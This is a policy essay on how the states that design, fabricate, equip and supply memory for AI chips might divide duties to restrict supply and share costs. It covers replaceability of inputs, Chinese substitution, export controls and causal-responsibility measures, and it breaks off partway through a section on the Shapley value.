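# Dividing Responsibility for AI Chips among the States that Design, Make, Equip and Supply Memory for Them

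## The chip chain and the question of who owes what

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models, joined in one package to memory fast enough to keep it supplied with data. No country makes one alone. American companies design most of the advanced ones, a Taiwanese company fabricates them with Dutch, Japanese and American tools, and South Korean companies make most of the memory. People worried about what advanced AI could do have therefore begun to look at the states that supply the hardware as well as the companies that train the models. If those states owe something for the risks their exports make possible, they need some way to divide the responsibility, which the structure of the supply chain makes difficult.

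### From specification to finished package

Rubin, a processor from the Californian company NVIDIA, is a convenient chip to follow. In May 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the systems built around Rubin were entering full production and would start shipping that autumn.

A chip begins as a specification of its calculations per second, memory and power use. Engineers turn this into an architecture and then into a layout of billions of transistors. Because that is far too many to draw by hand, they use electronic design automation (EDA), or design software, to simulate the circuit, check it for errors and prepare the physical layout for the factory. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, names three main suppliers: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the US-based arm of a German group. Designers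 also license ready-made blocks, such as processor cores from Arm, a British company with a Japanese owner. NVIDIA has no chip factory of its own, so at the end of this stage it has only a very large file containing the design.

The file goes to a foundry, a company that fabricates other companies' designs. The leading foundry is Taiwan's TSMC. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists TSMC and South Korea's Samsung as its foundries, but TSMC makes Rubin, on its 3-nanometer process (the number is now just the name of a manufacturing generation, not a measurement). TSMC's Arizona plant makes wafers for NVIDIA's previous generation of chips, but Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia prepares Vera Rubin for next AI wave* expected the first Rubin wafers to come from Taiwan, where the newer process and its associated packaging are concentrated.

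Inside the factory, machines repeat one cycle many times on a wafer, a thin disc of pure silicon. They lay down a film of material, print a pattern on it with light, etch the pattern into the film, and clean off the residue. Making a chip can involve more than a thousand process steps and as many as 500 specialized chemicals, according to OECD figures that Marciniak cites. The factory then cuts the wafer into dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do the computing. Rubin has two dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

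In lithography, the printing step, the Dutch company ASML is the only builder of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which the finest circuits need. A current EUV machine is about the size of a bus and costs some $150 million, according to a *WIRED* description cited in Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. ASML and Japan's Nikon both make the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print more coarsely. The tools for the rest of the cycle come mostly from American and Japanese companies. Among the American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research are strong in tools that deposit and etch films, and KLA is strong in inspection. Japan's Tokyo Electron and Screen are strong in etching and cleaning.

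None of these machines can replace another. Tokyo Electron and Screen, for example, make nearly all the "tracks" that coat wafers with light-sensitive resist, and the Dutch scanner needs coated wafers to print on. A toolmaker's role also continues after delivery. As Marciniak points out, a working production line needs service engineers, spare parts and continual adjustment, so a toolmaker's home government still has some influence over a machine years after its sale.

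A processor this fast would sit idle most of the time if it had to fetch data from ordinary memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking several memory dies and placing the stacks right beside the processor. Rubin carries 288 gigabytes of it. Three companies supply HBM in volume: South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung, and America's Micron. They make it in their own factories with imported tools. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) mentions reports that customers desperate for more memory have offered to pay for SK hynix's EUV machines. Making a single AI chip can therefore depend on Dutch equipment twice, for the processor and for the memory.

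The last step is advanced packaging, which joins processor dies and memory stacks into one unit. TSMC's process, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with wiring dense enough to carry the traffic between them. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections. Packaging used to be a cheap, undemanding part of chipmaking, but Epoch AI found that it was the main constraint on the supply of AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025.

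Packaging completes the chip. Companies such as Taiwan's Foxconn and Wistron then build it into servers. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin systems draw on more than 350 factories in 30 countries.

That count should make anyone cautious about listing the responsible parties. Five states recur between a chip's specification and its packaging: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They cover design, fabrication and packaging, tools, and memory. But Japan also supplies silicon wafers and photoresists, ASML depends on its own suppliers of lenses and lasers, and a factory can stop for lack of a cheap chemical if only one supplier makes it pure enough. Limiting the list to five states is a choice, and it needs a better justification than that they are the best known.

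### Enablers and what they may owe

An enabler is a state whose firms supply something that lets others build or run advanced AI, whether or not the state develops AI itself. Enabler responsibility is what a state owes because of what its firms supply. The United States is both an enabler and the home of leading AI developers. Its enabler responsibility does not include whatever it owes for the conduct of American AI laboratories or for its military's use of AI.

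Companies such as ASML sell the equipment, but governments decide which sales are lawful and can be more directly involved. NVIDIA's annual report gives two examples. In August 2025 the US government licensed some sales to China of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and officials said they expected the government to receive 15 percent or more of the revenue. A February 2026 license for another chip, the H200, requires every unit to pass through the United States for inspection, where it incurs a 25 percent tariff. A state that approves a sale, inspects the goods and collects money from it is a participant in that sale.

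The definition goes by the nationality of firms, which causes a problem when a factory is outside its owner's country. When TSMC makes wafers in Arizona, Taiwan is the enabler by ownership, but the United States has the inspectors and courts that can reach the plant. A drafter can attach duties to ownership, location or both, but must specify which.

Much of the interest in enablers comes from how few there are. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the narrow supply chain would help any government that later wants to restrain advanced AI, because new chips from a limited number of sources are easier to track and there are fewer plants to monitor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that many steps in the chip chain have only one manufacturer, while each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59. *An International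 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers that no state has adopted, says monitoring could start with HBM production, fabrication of processor dies, packaging and the steps after it, and key inputs such as EUV machines. These arguments concern what enablers can do, but people disagree about whether being able to prevent something creates a duty to prevent it.

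"Owing" is also ambiguous. A state may have to answer for past harm by explaining its part in it and perhaps paying compensation. It may have to prevent future harm by refusing a sale, tracking chips or letting inspectors into a factory. Or it may have to bear costs, such as lost sales, inspectors' salaries and support for an industry that has given up a market.

These are separate in practice. Suppose the Netherlands agrees to stop ASML from servicing certain machines abroad. The Dutch government has to do the preventing, because only it can give ASML that order under Dutch law. ASML bears the loss at first, but the other four states could make up part of it. Nobody has to have done anything wrong. Park (2026) argues for something similar in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, writing that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its controls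 impose on allied economies. On that view, one state restricts the company and another pays for part of the loss.

Dividing duties among the chip states is mainly about preventing harm and sharing costs. Holding a state responsible for past harm requires tracing the harm to particular chips and judging what the supplying government knew when it allowed them to leave the country. This takes time, and compensation would do little after the disasters that worry people most, because nobody could repair the damage. Past conduct may still matter somewhat, as a reason for one state to pay a larger share of the costs than another.

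### Why the parts do not add up

If the five governments met to settle their shares of responsibility, the Dutch minister could correctly say that a lithography machine is not an AI chip and that the Netherlands could not build such a chip alone. The South Korean minister could say the same about a stack of memory, the Taiwanese minister about a factory without designs or the tools to print them, and the American minister about a design file. No state can build an AI chip with its part alone, so if this excuses any of them, it excuses all five.

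A critic might answer that the Netherlands is responsible for the whole chip, because nobody would have built it without the Dutch machines. That is also true if nobody else can supply the machines. But the same argument applies to each of the other four states, which would make all five responsible for the whole chip.

Suppose that making a chip requires all five states, and let *v* be the value of what a group of states can produce, counting a finished chip as 1 and anything short of it as 0. Then *v*(*N*) = 1 for the full group *N*, and *v* = 0 for every smaller group. If a state's contribution is what it adds on its own, state *i* contributes *v*({*i*}) − *v*(∅) = 0, and the five contributions sum to 0 even though a chip exists. If its contribution is instead what would be lost if it withdrew from the full group, state *i* contributes *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*) = 1, and the contributions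 sum to 5 even though there is only one chip. Both sums are correct, but neither measure gives shares that add up to one chip.

The excuse is the weaker of the two replies because it depends on comparing each state's exports with a world in which nobody else exports anything, and no government faces that situation. When a scanner leaves the Netherlands for a foundry in Taiwan, the designs, the memory and the customers are already in place, and everyone involved knows this.

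The critic's reply is harder to dismiss, but its force depends on whether it is applied to costs or to prevention. It fails for costs. If a monitoring scheme needs $1 billion a year, charging each of the five states the full amount raises $5 billion, so somebody has to decide what fraction each state pays. The reply holds up better for prevention, because duties to prevent don't have to add up to a fixed total. Every driver on a road has a full duty to brake, even though the other drivers have one too. Five states could likewise each have a full duty to guard their own stage. The difficulty is then a practical one. A single irreplaceable supplier can stop a chip by refusing to supply it, so each government has a reason to hope that another will refuse and lose the sales.

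The arithmetic depends on the assumption that all five states are needed. A state whose product a rival could replace can argue that the chip would have existed anyway. Whether that is true depends on facts about markets and factories.

A drafter has little existing work to borrow from. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) observes that questions of fairness in semiconductor supply chains remain underexamined, despite the interest in AI ethics and governance.

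### What governments do now

No treaty divides duties of this kind among the chip states. The nearest existing practice is export control, under which a company needs a government license to sell certain goods to certain foreign buyers. The United States announced controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China in August 2022 and has revised them repeatedly since. In 2023 it persuaded Japan to restrict exports of important chipmaking tools. Japan and the Netherlands now both control exports of EUV and some DUV machines.

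Governments made these rules for national security, not AI safety. Park says the American controls aim to deny China the computing power for next-generation AI and advanced military capabilities. Licensing officials therefore consider where a chip is going and who owns the buyer, but hardly consider how carefully the buyer will build its models. An American laboratory that buys Rubin chips at home needs no export license, even if its plans are reckless. If states divided duties for the sake of safety, they would have to cover that laboratory too or explain why they had left it out.

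The two purposes do overlap. Controls on chipmaking tools keep fabrication from spreading to more states, and *The Closing Window* recommends preventing that spread to help with later monitoring. The license offices and technical definitions created for export control would also be useful to a safety agreement.

Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, includes Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, but its declaration gives no state a task of its own. Seven countries, among them Japan and South Korea, signed the declaration in December 2025, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The Netherlands joined in June 2026 (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026). The declaration's text, which accompanies the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the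 Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), is about economic security and prosperity, and in it the signatories recognize the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technologies. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a non-binding declaration of intent. The signatories of a companion declaration of June 2026 commit to pro-growth policies over strict rules on AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

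In November 2026 ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which sets out shared definitions of sensitive technology and plans for five working groups. It creates no treaty-like obligations (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). The signatories include the United States, Japan and South Korea, but not Taiwan, which fabricates the chips, or the Netherlands (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The Dutch government was by then opposing a US bill that would extend American controls to allied toolmakers if their governments do not adopt comparable ones (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026).

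## Finding which inputs, and which states, cannot be replaced

If one state refuses to sell something that another state also makes, the buyer changes supplier and the refusal achieves little. A duty to withhold therefore makes sense only for an irreplaceable input, one that nobody outside the agreeing states can supply in comparable quality and volume. A drafter can look for such inputs in four steps:

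1. List the inputs, down to the type of machine. "Chipmaking tools" is too broad, because a factory with spare etchers and no scanner makes nothing.
2. List the states whose firms supply each input, and note where the plants are as well as who owns them.
3. Find out who outside the group makes the same thing, or something a chip designer could use instead, and how good it is.
4. Estimate how much of it those outsiders could deliver, and by what year.

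China is the most important outsider because it has companies working at every stage of the supply chain. Evidence on their progress comes largely from market analysts, teardowns and anonymous sources, so any finding that an input or a state cannot be replaced needs a date and a margin of error.

### Every stage, but any supplier within it

The supply chain has a simple logical form. Let *C* stand for a finished AI chip, and let *D*, *S*, *F*, *P*, *T* and *M* stand for design, design software, fabrication, packaging, tools and memory. A chip needs all of them:

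*C* = *D* AND *S* AND *F* AND *P* AND *T* AND *M*

Tools break down further in the same way, into lithography AND coating AND deposition AND etching AND inspection. Within a stage, however, one supplier can stand in for another:

*M* = SK hynix OR Samsung OR Micron

Chip production stops if any one stage fails, but a stage fails only if all of its suppliers stop. The Netherlands can by itself halt the supply of new EUV machines, because ASML has no competitor. Halting the supply of HBM requires both South Korea and the United States, because one of the suppliers, Micron, is American.

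A strict yes-or-no test of which states are necessary excludes South Korea, although its companies make most of the world's HBM. Every group of states that can make a chip must include the United States, which supplies tools that nobody else makes. Any such group therefore already has Micron, an American company that also makes HBM, so South Korea's consent is never decisive.

The mistake lies in ignoring volume. The number of chips cannot exceed what the scarcest input allows:

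output ≤ the smallest, over all stages, of (total supply at that stage ÷ amount needed per chip)

Counterpoint Research put SK hynix at 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33 percent and Micron at 18 percent (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding), according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). If revenue roughly tracks volume and memory is the scarcest input, a South Korean refusal to supply memory would cut chip output by about four-fifths, while an American refusal to supply Micron's would cut it by less than a fifth. The drafter therefore has to decide how large a cut counts as stopping production, and if the threshold is half, South Korea would be able to stop it alone.

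Refusals also take effect at different speeds. Epoch AI estimates that foundries make the processor dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships, and that packaging, which requires the HBM, happens about 8 weeks before. A halt in memory deliveries would therefore reduce shipments within a few months, once stocks ran out. A halt in scanner deliveries would slow the building of new capacity, but installed scanners would keep working. Only an end to servicing would reduce existing factories' output.

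### Who supplies each stage now

National totals for the whole chip industry can make Taiwan look easier to replace than it is, because they cover every kind of chip, including the cheap ones in cars and washing machines. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks*, which passes on figures from industry and research bodies, gives Taiwan 18 percent of the world's wafer fabrication and China 24 percent. China also leads in assembly, testing and packaging, with 30 percent to Taiwan's 28. But at the 3- to 5-nanometer generations used for AI chips, Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at about 90 percent, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes CoWoS packaging as essentially under TSMC's control.

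Foundry revenue falls in between. TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026), which uses the same data. These figures again mix old and new generations.

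Shares of chip design also depend on what is counted. American companies account for 51 percent of all chip design, by Evertiq's figures, but the four largest designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) are all American. Evertiq puts the American share of design software at 68 percent, while Lin puts it at 96 percent. The lower figure also covers licensed design blocks, a market in which the British company Arm had 43 percent by Lin's count.

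Lin gives the most detailed shares for individual tools, though they rest on industry data from around 2021. The table combines them with the newer figures. Its last column applies the OR rule by listing the states that would all have to refuse to supply an input before it became unavailable.

| Input | Shares | States that would all have to withhold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | US 96% | United States (with Germany, if ownership decides) | Lin |
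| Fabrication at 3–5 nm | TSMC about 90% | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Epoch AI |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC, nearly all | Taiwan | Epoch AI |
| EUV scanners | ASML 100% | Netherlands | Lin |
| Immersion DUV scanners | ASML 91%, Nikon 9% | Netherlands, Japan | Lin |
| Resist-coating tracks | Screen and Tokyo Electron 96% | Japan | Lin |
| Electrochemical coating tools | Applied Materials and Lam Research 100% | United States | Lin |
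| Dielectric etching tools | Tokyo Electron 60%, Lam Research 36% | Japan, United States | Lin |
| HBM | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea, United States | Reuters |

The United States has a larger role than the usual picture of five states with one part each suggests. Besides its chip designers, it has Micron, which makes memory, and three large toolmakers. According to Evertiq, it accounts for 47 percent of all chipmaking equipment, against 26 percent for Japan and 18 percent for the whole European Union. It could block production at several separate points, while the Netherlands has a very strong hold over one.

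The usual account also leaves out Germany. Carl Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's scanners, and Trumpf makes the lasers that power the EUV light source. ASML has no ready alternative to either, so strictly speaking Germany is as necessary as the Netherlands and more necessary than South Korea. A first agreement could still leave Germany out, because a Dutch duty on the finished scanner covers the German parts inside it. That duty would not be enough if the Netherlands failed to perform it, or if a German supplier sold to anyone building a rival scanner.

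Austria's EV Group had 83 percent of the market for tools that bond and align wafers, and Germany's SUSS MicroTec had another 13 percent. Lin notes that policymakers have paid these tools little attention. They could matter more in future, because Huawei plans to use them to get around its lack of EUV.

### How much of each input goes to AI

Refusing to supply an input may be effective and still do a lot of unwanted damage. If the input goes into phones and medical scanners as well as AI chips, withholding it hurts people who have nothing to do with advanced AI.

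Epoch AI has estimated what share of the world's supply of three inputs went to AI in 2025. It worked out how many chips the four large American designers produced, mainly from their financial reports, multiplied that by the amount of each component in a chip, and divided by world supply. The four designers took over 90 percent of CoWoS packaging and of HBM by value, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic wafers. The remaining wafers went to companies such as Apple and Qualcomm.

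Epoch AI inferred chip numbers from revenue, and packaging capacity from analysts' reports, because the companies don't publish either. Its count also omits smaller designers, so AI's true share of each input is probably somewhat higher. These limitations don't change the main result, because no plausible error would raise a 12 percent share to 90 percent.

HBM and advanced packaging are therefore the most precise targets for a restriction. They were also the scarcest inputs in 2025, so withholding them would reduce output directly, with no spare supply to use up first.

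Even if AI takes only about an eighth of advanced wafers, a foundry can restrict AI chips without blocking the rest, because it receives the design file for everything it prints and can refuse an AI processor while accepting a phone chip. A toolmaker can't be this selective, because once ASML delivers a scanner, the buyer can print either kind of chip on it. If AI's share is that low, most of the production that a Dutch refusal prevents will have nothing to do with AI, which is a reason to aim tool restrictions at particular factories.

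By the same estimates, Taiwan's hold on AI chips depends at least as much on packaging as on fabrication. If TSMC has about 90 percent of advanced fabrication, other companies, chiefly Samsung and Intel, have about 10 percent, which is nearly as much as the four AI designers used. On wafer numbers alone, these companies could supply most of the AI industry if they dropped all their other customers. In practice, the designers would have to redo their layouts for a different process and might get fewer working chips from it. They would also need another source of CoWoS-class packaging, and there are currently hardly any.

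### What China can already replace

American controls have denied Chinese companies EUV machines for years and the better grades of HBM since December 2024. The results are the best available evidence of which inputs an excluded buyer can replace.

#### Memory

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has begun to make HBM3E, the type that accounted for most HBM revenue in mid-2026. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported production in small quantities. In October 2026, anonymous sources told Reuters that the yield, the share of chips that meet specifications, was 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix. One source said the product performed more like SK hynix's previous generation. CXMT did not comment. A month later, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) still found no Chinese company making HBM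 in volume.

Chinese firms had prepared for the cutoff. Epoch AI's quarterly figures show that buyers other than the four American designers took about 38 percent of HBM supply in late 2024, which fits reports of Chinese stockpiling before the controls began. In a comparison of Huawei and NVIDIA, Epoch AI estimates the stockpile at roughly 13 million stacks and expects it to run out in 2026. States that agree on a restriction and announce it months ahead should expect similar stockpiling.

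Huawei also found a way to use less HBM. About half of the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects it to produce in 2026 use slower, more ordinary memory. Those chips are suited to processing a user's prompt, which needs less memory bandwidth than generating the answer. Only about 240,000 chips were to use Chinese-made HBM, and given the yields reported since, even that number may be too high. A test of replaceability that covered only rival makers of HBM would miss this kind of redesign.

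#### Fabrication

SMIC has done better without EUV than many people expected. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a teardown of a Huawei phone chip, which found that SMIC's newest process, N+3, packs circuits about as densely as TSMC's N6, a process several generations old. SMIC achieves this density by printing the same layer repeatedly with DUV machines, which makes the process more complex and harder to control.

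A large AI processor is much harder to make with an acceptable yield than a phone chip, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects land at random on a wafer, with *d* of them per square millimeter, the share of good dies of area *A* is *e*^(−*dA*). Epoch AI illustrates the effect with a phone die of 137 square millimeters. If 70 percent of those work, *d* is about 0.0026, and only 12 percent of dies measuring 800 square millimeters would work. Apparently for this reason, Huawei's 2026 AI chip uses two dies of about 400 square millimeters, where the previous one used two of about 665. On the same assumptions, that change raises the yield per die from 18 percent to 35 percent. TechInsights judged in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that low yields would keep N+3 from being viable for data-center chips.

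For China, wafer capacity is less of a problem than yield. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers and below in 2026, or 720,000 a year, and 80,000 a month in 2027. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the four American designers used roughly 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025. SMIC's wafers hold fewer and slower working chips, and phone makers compete for them, but it would be unsafe to assume that China will run out of wafers. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC is aiming for 500,000 wafers a month by 2030.

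Sources differ on how tight this capacity is today. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck for Huawei's chips, but *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes manufacturing capacity as a more immediate constraint than design. Both may be right if Huawei gets the capacity it needs and smaller designers do not.

#### Lithography, packaging and design

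EUV is the hardest input for China to replace. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine. The think tank ORF Middle East calls it a breakthrough but says it is not yet commercially viable. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese efforts to build advanced lithography machines will succeed before 2030. Until then, it expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometer process, with about half the transistor density of TSMC's best.

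An outsider could catch up soonest in packaging. China has large, experienced packaging companies and can still buy many of the tools for joining dies. Huawei intends to stack processor dies to make up for its coarser circuits, and Epoch AI found that export controls don't cover most of the bonding and alignment tools this requires. These include wafer bonders from EV Group and machines from the Dutch company Besi. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in early 2025 to 45 percent by the end of the year. But Huawei doesn't plan to use stacking in AI chips until 2030, and hot, intricate processors are harder to stack than memory.

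Chinese engineers can design AI chips. Lin observes that design software and licensed blocks are easier to transfer than machines, and that American dominance in such software and blocks has not kept other countries out of chip design. But China lacks a design as good as NVIDIA's. The best Huawei chip of 2026 does about half the arithmetic of NVIDIA's H100, which first shipped in 2022.

#### What the gap means for safety

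Epoch AI combines these stages by counting output in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same computing power on paper. It expects Huawei to produce 880,000 in 2026, less than 4 percent of NVIDIA's 23 million. Without stockpiled or smuggled memory, Huawei's output would remain around 1 percent of NVIDIA's through 2028. Measured by memory bandwidth, its share would be somewhat higher, at 3.2 percent in 2028. Even if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as it gets from Chinese makers, its computing power output would rise to only about 11 percent of NVIDIA's.

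Those ratios are the right measure for a commercial or military race, but they are less reassuring for an agreement about AI risk, because 880,000 H100-equivalents could fill eight clusters of 100,000 each. If the danger comes from a single reckless developer with one very large cluster, a country can be far behind NVIDIA in volume and still have enough chips for that cluster. "Comparable volume" therefore has to mean comparable to the amount the agreement is meant to prevent, and by that standard China may already have replaced more than its market share suggests.

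Withholding an input also encourages others to replace it. ORF Middle East argues that China's EUV prototype shows that pressure speeds up self-reliance, and recommends that Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India build their own rival to ASML's machines. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to the controls. Both can be true, because a restriction can set its target back several years and also give it a reason to make sure the same restriction won't work again. The drafter should expect an irreplaceable input to become replaceable over time, probably sooner if it is withheld.

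### When plants move

New plants in the United States and Japan seldom enable outsiders to replace an input, but they change which government can stop its supply.

TSMC has a plant in Arizona and, since 2024, one in Kumamoto, Japan, that makes older generations of chips. The Japanese government is also backing a new foundry, Rapidus, that aims to make 2-nanometer chips on Hokkaido. SK hynix has announced an HBM packaging plant in Indiana, planned for 2028. Micron, by contrast, is an American company that makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

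If a Taiwanese duty to stop making certain chips covered only plants in Taiwan, TSMC could keep making them in Arizona unless the United States had accepted a matching duty. Taiwan could still control Arizona wafers that had to return to Taiwan for packaging, but not those packaged in the United States. Each new country with a plant therefore adds an alternative source, and the duty at that stage has to cover one more government.

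These changes will be slow. Counterpoint expects most major new memory plants to start production only in 2028, the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 reports in *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). A division of duties drawn up now could use today's plant locations for about two years before needing much revision.

### When a duty should lapse or move

US export regulations have long had a test called foreign availability. The government can lift a national-security control if buyers can get an item of comparable quality from non-American sources in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. An agreement among the chip states could use a similar test for items available from outside the group.

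The test should measure how much output the duty still prevents. For a given input, let *a* be the number of AI chips that outsiders could make while the group withholds it, and *b* the number they could make if the group sold it freely and everything else stayed the same. The duty prevents a share 1 − *a*/*b* of the chips outsiders could otherwise make. Suppose China can make processor dies for 3 million chips a year but has enough HBM for only 500,000. Withholding HBM then prevents five-sixths of the possible output. If Chinese HBM production grows until it can supply all 3 million, withholding HBM prevents almost nothing, and the restrictions that matter are those that keep China from making more or better dies.

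At that point South Korea's duty to refuse sales should lapse, and the emphasis should move to tools. South Korea could still have to report where its HBM goes and pay part of the cost of restrictions elsewhere in the chain, since neither duty depends on being the only supplier.

Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, it expects NVIDIA's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9. Memory would still hold Huawei back in 2028, but Huawei's weaker processors would hold it back almost as much. A first full review in 2028 would fit this forecast and the opening of the new memory plants, with shorter checks each year in case the forecast is wrong.

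The parties will disagree about the evidence, because a state that has given up sales gains if the review finds its product replaceable, while a state that fears the buyer gains from the opposite finding. An independent technical panel should make the finding, and it should rely on deliveries over several quarters, not on announcements. With CXMT's HBM3E, a rule triggered by the first reports of production would have released South Korea from its duty while most of CXMT's chips were still failing inspection.

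Outsiders might also reach a dangerous amount of computing power while the duty is still keeping them from getting much more. Ending the duty then would make things worse, but the duty would not be enough on its own, so the agreement should require members to seek terms with the new producer. That would probably mean inviting China to accept duties of its own.

The review should be able to add duties as well as remove them. If Huawei's stacked processors succeed, wafer bonders will become one of the inputs that China most needs and cannot easily make. Austria, which makes them but is rarely counted as a chip power, would then have a stronger claim to a place in the agreement than some original members.

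## Measuring each state's contribution

If the chip states agree to fund inspectors, or to compensate a company that has given up a market, someone has to decide what percentage of the cost each state should pay. Knowing that a state is hard to replace doesn't settle its share, because there are at least four ways to convert how much a state is needed into a percentage. On nearly the same facts, they put South Korea's share anywhere between zero and half.

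A simplified chain makes them easier to compare. In it, each of the five states supplies something irreplaceable. The United States supplies chip designs and etching tools, Taiwan fabrication and packaging, the Netherlands EUV scanners, Japan resist-coating machines, and South Korea memory. The chain omits Germany and other suppliers to keep the arithmetic short. In a variant, the United States also makes 20 percent of the HBM, an illustrative figure close to Micron's real share.

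### Would the chip exist without this state?

Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened but for what the defendant did. This but-for test is the withdrawal measure that gave the five chip states a total of 5. The same difficulty arises in medicine. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) considers a smoker who worked with asbestos and developed lung cancer. Both exposures may have been necessary, so scoring them separately can produce a total well over 100 percent.

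When there are more causes than the outcome required, the test fails in the opposite direction. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) takes an example from an American legal restatement in which three people lean on a parked car at the top of a mountain and it rolls over the edge. Any two of them would have been enough. Each can truthfully say the car would have gone over anyway, so the test clears all three. Three memory makers with plenty of spare capacity could make the same defense.

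Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with the surplus by counting how far each party was from being decisive. Their degree of responsibility is

1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party alone. If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch before a sixth voter's choice decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every voter on the winning side scores 1. Each person leaning on the car scores 1/2, because one of the others would have to step back first.

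In a chip chain where every state is needed, each state is decisive without any other change, so *k* is 0 and every state scores 1, as under the but-for test. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge this limit in voting, where a lone voter who decides a 1–0 election and a voter on the winning side of a 100–99 election both score 1, though the second may feel much less responsible. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

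They also propose giving the parties weights. A party's score is its own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the weight of whatever else has to change. Their example is a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses when one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They give each person an unweighted score of 1/2, but by their own rule both should score 1, since removing either load would have saved the porch. Weights don't help in such a case, because when nothing else has to change, the formula divides a party's weight by itself and gives 1 whatever that weight is.

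Once the United States makes a fifth of the memory, South Korea's score depends on how the drafter defines the outcome and the actors. If the outcome is the present volume of chips, a Korean refusal alone would prevent it, so South Korea still scores 1. If the outcome is that any AI chips exist, a Korean refusal would prevent it only if Micron stopped too, so South Korea scores 1/2. If the drafter also treats the United States as a single actor that supplies everything or nothing, South Korea's score under this second outcome falls to 0, because removing the American memory would also remove the American designs, and no change could make South Korea decisive.

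Individual chips raise a similar problem. In another of Chockler and Halpern's cases, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0. Suzy's is 1 if the model includes the possibility that Billy misses, and 1/2 if it doesn't. A South Korean memory stack inside a finished package is like Suzy's rock, and a Micron stack that the customer would otherwise have bought is like Billy's.

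Governments license exports without knowing whether a rival would fill the order. For such cases, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility across the situations the decision-maker thinks possible, weighted by probability. Suppose officials in Seoul see a 30 percent chance that others could supply enough memory to keep some chips in production. South Korea's degree of blame for the existence of those chips is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.85. This measure conveniently accounts for uncertainty about Chinese or American memory, but the five states' scores still don't add up to 1.

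### Averaging over every order of joining

The Shapley value divides a whole into shares. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines it by imagining that the players arrive in random order, with every order equally likely. Each player gets credit for what it adds to what the earlier arrivals could do, and its share is the average of that credit over all the orders.

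Written as a formula, state *i*'s share is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [(*s* − 1)! (*n* − *s*)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)]

As before, *v* is what a group can produce. The sum runs over every group *S* that includes state *i*, *s* is the number of states in that group, and *n* is the total number of states. The fraction with the factorials is the probability that *i*'s arrival completes exactly that group.

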